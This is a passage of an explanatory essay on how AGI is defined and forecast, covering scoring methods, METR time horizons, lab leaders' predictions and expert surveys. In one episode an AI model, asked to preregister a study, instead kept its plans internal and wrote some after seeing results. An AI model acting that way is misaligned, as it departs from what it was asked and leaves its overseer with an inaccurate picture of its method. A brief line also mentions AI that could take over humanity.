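*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) turns the objection into a formula. It uses the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. The lower *p* is, the less high scores can make up for low ones. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For the invented AI with eight scores of 95 and two of 10, these values are 78, 61, 35 and 10.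 Fourati's own measure averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with the 58% he gives as GPT-5's arithmetic mean (one point above the published total).

Fourati is right that strengths shouldn't cancel out a total failure, but his figures look more exact than they are. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. That result depends heavily on the number he chose. If he had treated the missing memory as 1% of the human standard instead of about a millionth, the result would have been 39. He also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

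His more useful result comes from raising the score for the weakest ability, memory storage, from 0 to 30% and leaving the others unchanged. With the published scores, this raises the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean from 0 to 54. So if abilities do depend on one another, a single advance in memory could bring AGI much closer. People who stress the missing ability tend to have longer timelines, but their rule allows for sudden jumps.

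Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of the criticism. They warn that their total score could mislead, since an AI with 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. For instance, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at the start of every session. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

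The ten equal weights are also a choice. Aguilera Briones notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the method of combining them to whoever applies it. A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and many graduates would lose points on geometry or rhythm.

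Hendrycks and colleagues published the 57% score in October 2025, when they thought 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 they still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and they have not published a score for any 2026 model that would show how much of the gap remains. Anyone can grade a newer model, since the tests are descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals.

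### Legg's two finish lines

Shane Legg uses two thresholds to account for AI's uneven abilities. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, so an AI that fails at something most people find easy has not reached it, however impressive it is elsewhere. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only a few exceptional people have managed, such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony.

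An AI with jagged abilities could meet some of the requirements for full AGI before it reaches minimal AGI. It might prove theorems that no mathematician had proved, which belongs to full AGI, but still be unable to learn a new colleague's preferences over a week, which minimal AGI requires. Achievements at the top of the human range are therefore poor evidence that an AI has reached minimal AGI, and its failures matter more in judging whether it has.

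In 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI "by 2028", and in November 2026 he gave a 65% chance of it "before 2028". If "by 2028" meant by the start of that year, the deadline is the same and his probability rose by only 15 percentage points. If it meant by the end of 2028, the new deadline is a year earlier, and he has changed his mind much more.

Suppose Legg originally spread his 50% evenly over 2026, 2027 and 2028, or about 17% for each year. By November 2026 that year was almost over, and in September he had called it premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI. With 2026 ruled out, the old forecast would give 2027 a chance of 17 out of the remaining 83, or about 20%. On this reading, he went from 20% to 65% for the same event and deadline. Legg did not publish such a breakdown, so the 20% is only an illustration.

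Neither forecast gives a date for full AGI. In 2025 Legg thought it might arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. A headline saying he expects "AGI" before 2028 is accurate in his terms, but readers who imagine an artificial Einstein are thinking of full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033 on his estimate.

### How often the AI has to succeed

An AI that can do a task may still fail at it some of the time. METR accounts for this with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. It gives an AI a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

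In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes. The length of task the model could handle therefore depended on how much failure its user would accept.

The required success rate can even change which model appears to be ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% time horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 but a slightly longer 80% time horizon.

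| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 95% (calculated from the first two rows) | about 2 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The last row is extrapolated from METR's curve, on which each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5, going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, and the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%), so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. At that rate, odds of 19 to 1 (95%) require tasks of only about two minutes. This goes beyond the success rates METR reported, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

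METR's estimates were also rough. Its 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, and the gap between the two models' 80% time horizons is too small to mean much. METR later revised its tasks, which raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than that.

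People also fail at long tasks, so a fair definition of AGI would require the success rate of the workers the AI is supposed to match, not 100%. That rate differs between jobs. A writer can use an AI even if half the slogans it suggests are bad, but a hospital couldn't accept that failure rate in prescriptions. If a definition doesn't specify reliability, one forecaster can date AGI to the first time an AI succeeds at a month-long project, while another waits until it succeeds nearly every time.

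### The last 1% of tasks

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, thinks a stricter definition brings a problem of its own. Forecasters have asked, for example, a fairly exact question: when will AI be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs? The answer depends heavily on how hard the last few jobs are to replace. Ord suggests that people might reserve some jobs for humans because someone has to take legal responsibility, or because customers want a personal relationship. If those make up more than 1% of remote jobs, AI may never reach the 99% threshold, even if it has changed almost everything else.

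The final stretch can add years to a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of remote jobs AI can't do starts at 100% and halves every year. AI can do 50% of the jobs after one year and 90% after about three years and four months. Reaching 99% takes the same time again, and so does reaching 99.9%, which comes about ten years after the start. Two forecasters who agreed on this entire path could still give dates nine years apart if one defined AGI as doing "most" remote jobs and the other as doing virtually all of them.

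Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, describes a similar pattern from experience. In what he calls a "march of nines," getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as getting to 90%, and getting to 99.9% took as much again. A car that drives itself well in a demonstration may therefore be years from driving without supervision. The comparison applies less to tasks where mistakes do little harm. A programmer, for example, can test an AI's code before using it.

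Ord proposes forecasting something vaguer but more important, such as when AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI had passed these points, as they already do about AGI. Ord accepted that the points were vague, but said he knew of no exact definition that served the same purpose. He wants to know when people must be prepared by, which has little to do with when AI can do the last 1% of remote jobs. His argument is persuasive for planning but less helpful for judging forecasts afterwards, because a forecaster with a vague target can always claim to have been nearly right.

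### "Almost" AGI in November 2026

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and concluded that it "almost" matched most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He noted that this bar leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, since computer tasks are only part of them.

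Mollick gave the model several open-ended projects. In one, it had to find an unanswered question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. The paper compared Colorado, which cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, with the UK, which raised its fee from £12 to £50. Registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado and fell by about 17% in the UK, with no comparable change in later business activity in either place. Mollick thought the design was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

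The paper was also 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked the model to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. The model instead kept its plans inside the project, and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. No human has fully checked the findings.

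Mollick had a similar experience when he asked for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. In a third project, the model read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a business that would sell news of upcoming park and water projects to equipment sales representatives. Mollick rated the plan highly but stopped before launch, partly because it depended on the model easily setting up systems that didn't yet exist.

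According to Mollick, the model's main weaknesses are now in taste, judgement and knowing when to stop, which are harder to test than the simple errors and hallucinations that used to be the main problem. On his definition, "almost" seems a fair word for what he saw. But he chose the projects and judged most of the results himself, and he did not give human experts the same assignments. He also supplied some of the judgement that the model lacked, so its weakest abilities took up a few minutes of his time. If it had worked alone, they might have spoiled the whole project, as the two weak steps do in the ten-step job.

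Todd thinks some of the gaps between today's models and AGI are in the models' raw skills. Some people would say the intelligence is already there and developers only have to add the right scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Todd replies that building the scaffolding is a large part of the challenge, and that we don't have AGI until somebody has built that scaffolding. He also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring that an employer would prefer the AI to a human for almost any job.

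### Whether progress leads to the goal

So far, "close" has meant that an AI is partway along a path to AGI, but an old objection holds that there may be no such path. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy". They assumed that their first programs lay on a continuum with human intelligence, so that any improvement brought the programs nearer to it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In Mitchell's account, the obstacle researchers kept meeting was common sense.

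The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems keep improving at tasks that people can specify and score.
2. Systems can improve at such tasks without gaining whatever makes human intelligence general.
3. Today's methods don't supply the missing ingredient.
4. Therefore, rising scores don't show that AGI is close.

Both sides accept the first premise. The second is certainly true of some tasks, such as chess, where programs went from beginner to world champion without getting better at conversation. Whether it is true of a particular test depends on what the test measures, and the sceptics' best candidates have been tests of learning something new.

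Recent results cast doubt on this premise. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles like small video games, in which an AI has to work out the rules as it plays. When the test came out, Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that within months GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software connecting it to the test.

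ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays within the range of human efficiency. This counts against the suspicion that the model simply tried far more moves than a person would, which is roughly what the test's designers had expected. The result is good evidence that models can now learn some unfamiliar things quickly, and Chollet had said beforehand what such a result would mean, so this interpretation is hard to dismiss as hindsight. The ability is narrower than general intelligence, though. The games are short, their rules don't change, and a high score doesn't require the AI to remember anything the following week.

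Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has defended the third premise more forcefully than the others. In September 2026 he was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions and to plan, and that training on text can't provide one.

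One of his arguments is that errors compound because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and the chance falls quickly toward zero as answers get longer.

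The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Newer models often check their work and backtrack. If a model caught and repaired 95% of its errors, its chance of getting through the same 1,000 pieces would be 95%. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that models have become much better at avoiding errors or recovering from them, at least in software. This growth doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim about models of the world, which he could still support with weaknesses in robotics or physical reasoning. Developers can also add new methods to language models, as they have already done with images, tools and training by trial and error. If one of these additions supplies what LeCun thinks is missing, a system built on a language model could become AGI even if he is right about pure language models.

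Karpathy objects to the schedule and not to the direction, though his doubts are often grouped with LeCun's. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI agents couldn't yet work like employees because they couldn't learn continually from what people told them, were poor at using a computer, and didn't handle images and other media well enough. He considered these problems solvable but hard, and based his ten-year estimate on his experience of how long such problems take.

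Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade before any of the 2026 models existed, and progress on his list has been uneven. Mollick's model worked out how to reprogram a small keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it on the first attempt, which suggests that using a computer is less of an obstacle than it was. Lasting memory is harder to judge, because developers can imitate it by storing notes and feeding them back to the model. A decade may be too long if notes are good enough for most work. But if an employee's value comes mainly from what she has absorbed over several years, an AI that relies on notes could remain almost human-level for a long time.

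Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that rising scores are not enough to show that AGI is close, and it could still be close. The monkey can't reach the moon because climbing can't take it that far. Nobody has shown that today's AI has a similar limit, and somebody could discover the missing ingredient next year. A forecaster who accepts the first-step argument should therefore widen her timeline and put more weight on late dates, but she has no reason to rule out early ones.

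## What laboratory leaders mean when they give a date

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, by which he meant an AI with every human cognitive ability. In August that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, which left the standard to his own judgement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has named 2026 or 2027 for an AI that beats almost everyone at almost everything. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has named 2025 and then 2026, and at least once he was predicting an AI smarter than any single person.

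### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis has the steadiest definition of the four. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that he uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that strong scores on narrow tests are not enough. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but forgets last week's instructions would not qualify.

He has also proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The system would have some help from Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is central to the theory. Even so, hardly any physicist of the time could have derived the rest, so the test demands far more than "human-level" suggests. It would also be hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models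 train on, and any later physics that slipped into the training data would invalidate the result.

Whether Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg depends on whether he thinks an AI must be able to derive general relativity to count as AGI. That ability belongs to what Legg calls full AGI, which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg if he requires it, and slightly less optimistic if he requires only the abilities of ordinary people.

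In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, or possibly sooner, and his October estimate means late 2028 to late 2029. In ten months, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six.

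Press accounts disagree about the estimate Hassabis gave earlier in 2026. The Wall Street Journal's October profile puts it at three to five years, which fits "about 2030" if he said it in the spring. But The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets reported longer windows from Davos and from the India AI Impact Summit in February. If they were right, he probably shortened his estimate mostly between February and May. Nobody disputes that it got shorter, and Hassabis himself said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

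In April 2026 he listed what today's systems still lack. They don't learn continuously from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they make basic reasoning mistakes even though they can solve difficult mathematical problems. He also wants them to be more consistent. His date is therefore partly a forecast that researchers will solve several open problems within three years. Tom's Guide attributes some of his confidence to progress with agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multistep tasks), which he has called a practice run for AGI. Better agents are good evidence of progress on reasoning and consistency, but weaker evidence of progress on continuous learning, because developers can imitate it with stored notes.

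### Altman's changing use of the word

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date and didn't say which definition he meant, though the one in OpenAI's Charter was the obvious candidate. A month later he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

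In August 2025, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and people define it differently. He mentioned one definition, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but pointed out that the nature of work keeps changing. He still used the term that autumn, when he described OpenAI's aim as a "personal AGI" that would help people at work and in everyday life, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports. This describes a product, and a fairly modest assistant might fit it. OpenAI set dates for narrower goals. It aimed to have an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and an autonomous AI researcher by early 2028.

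Altman gave a date for AGI itself in August 2026, when Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 2026). Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. This forecast is easy to satisfy because OpenAI only has to have the system, not release it, and Altman decides whether it counts as AGI.

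Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae notes that this is an internal estimate and that there is no universal scale for measuring progress toward AGI. Even if there were an agreed scale, progress could be slowest over the last 20%.

Altman expected Astra, then unreleased, to be OpenAI's first model that could invent new things in a significant way, and he thought this ability especially close to what he means by AGI. The Charter's requirement is different, and an AI could meet either requirement without the other. For example, it could make discoveries in mathematics but be unable to do most paid jobs. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematical problem, solved the parts and assembled a possible proof. That is some evidence of invention, but it shows little about whether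 AI can do most of the work in an economy.

In December, three months after OpenAI launched Astra, Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that progress would keep accelerating through 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Rediff (2026) reports no new AGI date from the speech. Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, but that prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

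### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei avoids the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he called it imprecise and said it had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", and defined it in more detail than the other three leaders have defined AGI. A powerful AI:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics;
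- can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video and the internet;
- works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would;
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a much higher standard than matching the median worker. The number of copies matters as much as their intelligence, because his essay is about how quickly AI could speed up science. A single AI genius that needed a whole data centre to run wouldn't meet his definition.

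Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so 2026 is only the near end of his range. He was firmer at Davos in January 2025, where he said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Being better than almost all humans is easier than being smarter than a Nobel laureate, but "almost all things", taken literally, includes physical work such as plumbing.

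In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard from a small and rather hostile website, gives the company's forecast as AGI by early 2027, which brings back the term Amodei had rejected.

He came closest to giving a full distribution in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He put about 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. If he was this uncertain at Davos a year earlier, his flat prediction there left out a lot of doubt. In a September 2026 essay, he called for a slower pace at the frontier, which would push those dates back.

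### Musk's successive deadlines

Musk has set many deadlines for AI while barely defining what would meet them. In May 2024 he predicted AGI "next year", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Late in 2024 he predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. By early 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of that year and superintelligence by 2027. Intelligibberish complains that he moves the deadline back twelve months each January, and the move from 2025 to 2026 fits that pattern.

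The meaning of "smarter than any single human" depends on how many fields the AI has to be smarter in. If one is enough, chess programs met the definition in 1997, when one beat the world's best player, but an AI that has to beat the best person in every field is close to superintelligence.

In October 2025 Musk gave Grok 5, his company's next model, a 10% chance of being AGI. The October 2025 edition of Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* also lists his prediction that AI would surpass individual human intelligence by the end of that year. These predictions are consistent if he thinks AGI is harder to achieve, or if he expected a competitor to surpass human intelligence first, but he didn't explain which.

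Some of his dates are for something other than AGI. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would bypass code by the end of the year, to which Zvi replied "No" in *AI #156 Part 1*. That forecast is about how people will make software and could come true without AGI. Musk and Altman have also both talked of a "singularity", which usually means a stage well beyond AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained that neither had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he called such claims practically part of a chief executive's job.

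The table lists the main forecasts, with relative dates such as "in two to three years" converted into calendar dates.

| Leader | When he spoke | What he was predicting | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | December 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | The same | About 2030, possibly sooner |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
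| Altman | January 2025 | AGI as "traditionally understood" | None |
| Altman | August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Altman | December 2026 | The smartest thing humanity knows of | OpenAI's next class of models |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A country of geniuses | 2027 to early 2029, at about even odds |
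| Musk | May 2024 | AGI, undefined | 2025 |
| Musk | Late 2024 | Smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 |
| Musk | Early 2026 | AGI, undefined | By the end of 2026 |

### Money and influence

All four men stand to gain if people believe that AGI is near. AFP noted that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* called company heads "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they can, and compared relying on them to relying on tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. Marcus adds in *Promises are cheap* that executives face no penalty for wrong predictions, and he wants newspapers to report conflicts of interest and past records alongside each new prediction.

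The objection gives a good reason to discount what the leaders say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, and then hears a chief executive say that it will. If the executive would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise her estimate only to 39%. If she heard it instead from an independent expert who would say it 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 66%. If the executive would say it whether or not it was true, her estimate should stay at 30%.

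Incentives don't always favour dramatic forecasts, either. In 2025 Altman and Amodei warned of heavy job losses. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* describes how both had softened their tone by May 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. The MIT economist David Autor suggested that the executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or realised that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business.

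Hassabis has acknowledged that he intends some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That motive is more public-spirited than raising money, but a date chosen to get attention may be as unreliable as one chosen to attract investors.

### How the leaders' forecasts have turned out

If self-interest distorts the leaders' forecasts, the distortion should appear in their track record. Todd estimates that when they forecast six months, the actual time was six to 18 months. By that estimate, they were only slightly too optimistic. The other forecasts he reviewed included some from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025.

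The table sets some of these forecasts, including his own, against the outcomes.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
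| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

These results make the leaders look better by comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Anyone who trusted the panel over the leaders would have been further off on the mathematics and programming tests. Todd has some stake in this conclusion, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also reports his own bad forecasts. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematical problem by the end of 2027, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026.

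Todd's finding about the leaders is a rule of thumb for forecasts made months ahead. It is unclear how to apply it to dates years away, because it fits both a fixed delay and one that grows with the length of the forecast. Events expected in six months came up to a year late, so they took up to three times as long as predicted. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is also off by up to a year, AGI would arrive between October 2028 and October 2030. If AGI takes up to three times as long as he predicts, the range extends to October 2035, almost exactly the end of the range he gave in December 2025.

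Much of Todd's evidence also comes from benchmarks, which may exaggerate how useful AI is at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He had little data from Anthropic, and five months is a short period, but his findings are a serious reason not to treat the benchmark scores Todd cites as evidence about jobs.

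The leaders' predictions have been least accurate about AI's practical effects. Altman says OpenAI has been "roughly right" about technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic implications, according to Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026). In April 2025 Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, predicted that companies would have AI employees with their own memories, roles and login details within a year. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called him "dead wrong". Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, but those who predicted it would transform the world are still waiting. The leaders' record therefore gives more reason to trust their dates for an AI that can pass hard tests than their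 dates for one that does most of the world's work.

Other scorecards give different results because they apply different rules. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, and its misses include predictions by Altman, Amodei and Musk. It deliberately picks the loudest claims and counts anything late as a miss. If an event predicted for six months' time happened after nine, the forecast would be a miss on the ledger but only slightly too optimistic for Todd. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at survey questions with exact scoring rules. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So forecasters can be accurate a year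 ahead when everyone agrees on what they are predicting.

### Scoring a forecast when its definition moves

Amodei's best-known forecast shows that a prediction can be hard to score even when it doesn't use the word AGI. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app was for and how to design it, so he was predicting that AI would write the code, not that programmers would lose their jobs.

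That October, Amodei said the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*. His original statement had no such limit. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) interpreted the forecast charitably, as applying to Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had probably not come true. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) criticized it less harshly, saying Amodei's main fault was putting the point too simply.

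By then he had made a more ambitious prediction. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. This deadline was later than the one in his first coding forecast, but the new forecast also covered the whole job rather than only writing the code.

In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus says Amodei predicted in August 2023 that AGI would arrive in two to three years, and accuses him of quietly postponing it. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article also complained that Amodei's forecast had stayed at "2–3 years". But in the 2023 interview, Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of about an hour, which AI had arguably achieved by August 2026. At Davos in 2025, he gave roughly the same timeline for AI that was better than almost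 all humans at almost all things, which is far more demanding. Marcus is right that the predicted date moved back, but he treats two different predictions as one.

A fair scorer should therefore judge each forecast by the definition its author gave at the time, and ignore any later narrowing or widening. Under this rule Amodei's 90% forecast was a miss even if it is true today, and his 2023 forecast was arguably a hit even though AGI in Marcus's sense hasn't arrived. If the author gave no definition, the scorer has to supply one or decline to score. *2025 in AI predictions* recommends turning claims about AGI into something measurable, because the term is becoming less useful. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks vague predictions as unfalsifiable and leaves them out. This is more honest than guessing what someone meant, but it rewards vagueness, since Musk's undefined "AGI next year"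 isn't scored while Amodei's more precise statement about code counts against him.

Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 can be scored only as a prediction of what he will say. If he announces then that OpenAI has AGI, he will have been right on his own terms, but testing would still be needed to establish whether the system can do most economically valuable work.

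## How surveys and forecasting questions word AGI, and what the wording does to the date

Altman never said what would count as his forecast coming true, so he gets to decide whether it has. Surveys and forecasting sites try to avoid this problem by defining the event before asking people when it will happen. Three organisations produce many of the dates people cite: AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers; Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast; and the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a standing panel. Their respondents give AGI, or something like it, a 50% chance of arriving by dates that range from 2028 to 2098.

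Different people answer each survey and forecasting question, which accounts for some of the spread in dates. But AI Impacts has also asked similar people about two descriptions of nearly the same event, and the answers for the two descriptions were decades apart.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all of the 2023 questions match those of the two earlier rounds, so the results are easy to compare (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2023 round was the largest. It had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 15% of those invited replied.

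The survey used two definitions of human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines can do every task without human help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so either event could happen before any employer had replaced workers with machines.

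The 1,714 people who forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive gave it a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) gave it a 50% chance by 2116.

This is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every job, so FAOL has arrived too. FAOL could also arrive first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. A consistent forecaster should therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any date. Her median date for FAOL should be no later than her median for HLMI, but the researchers as a group put it 69 years later.

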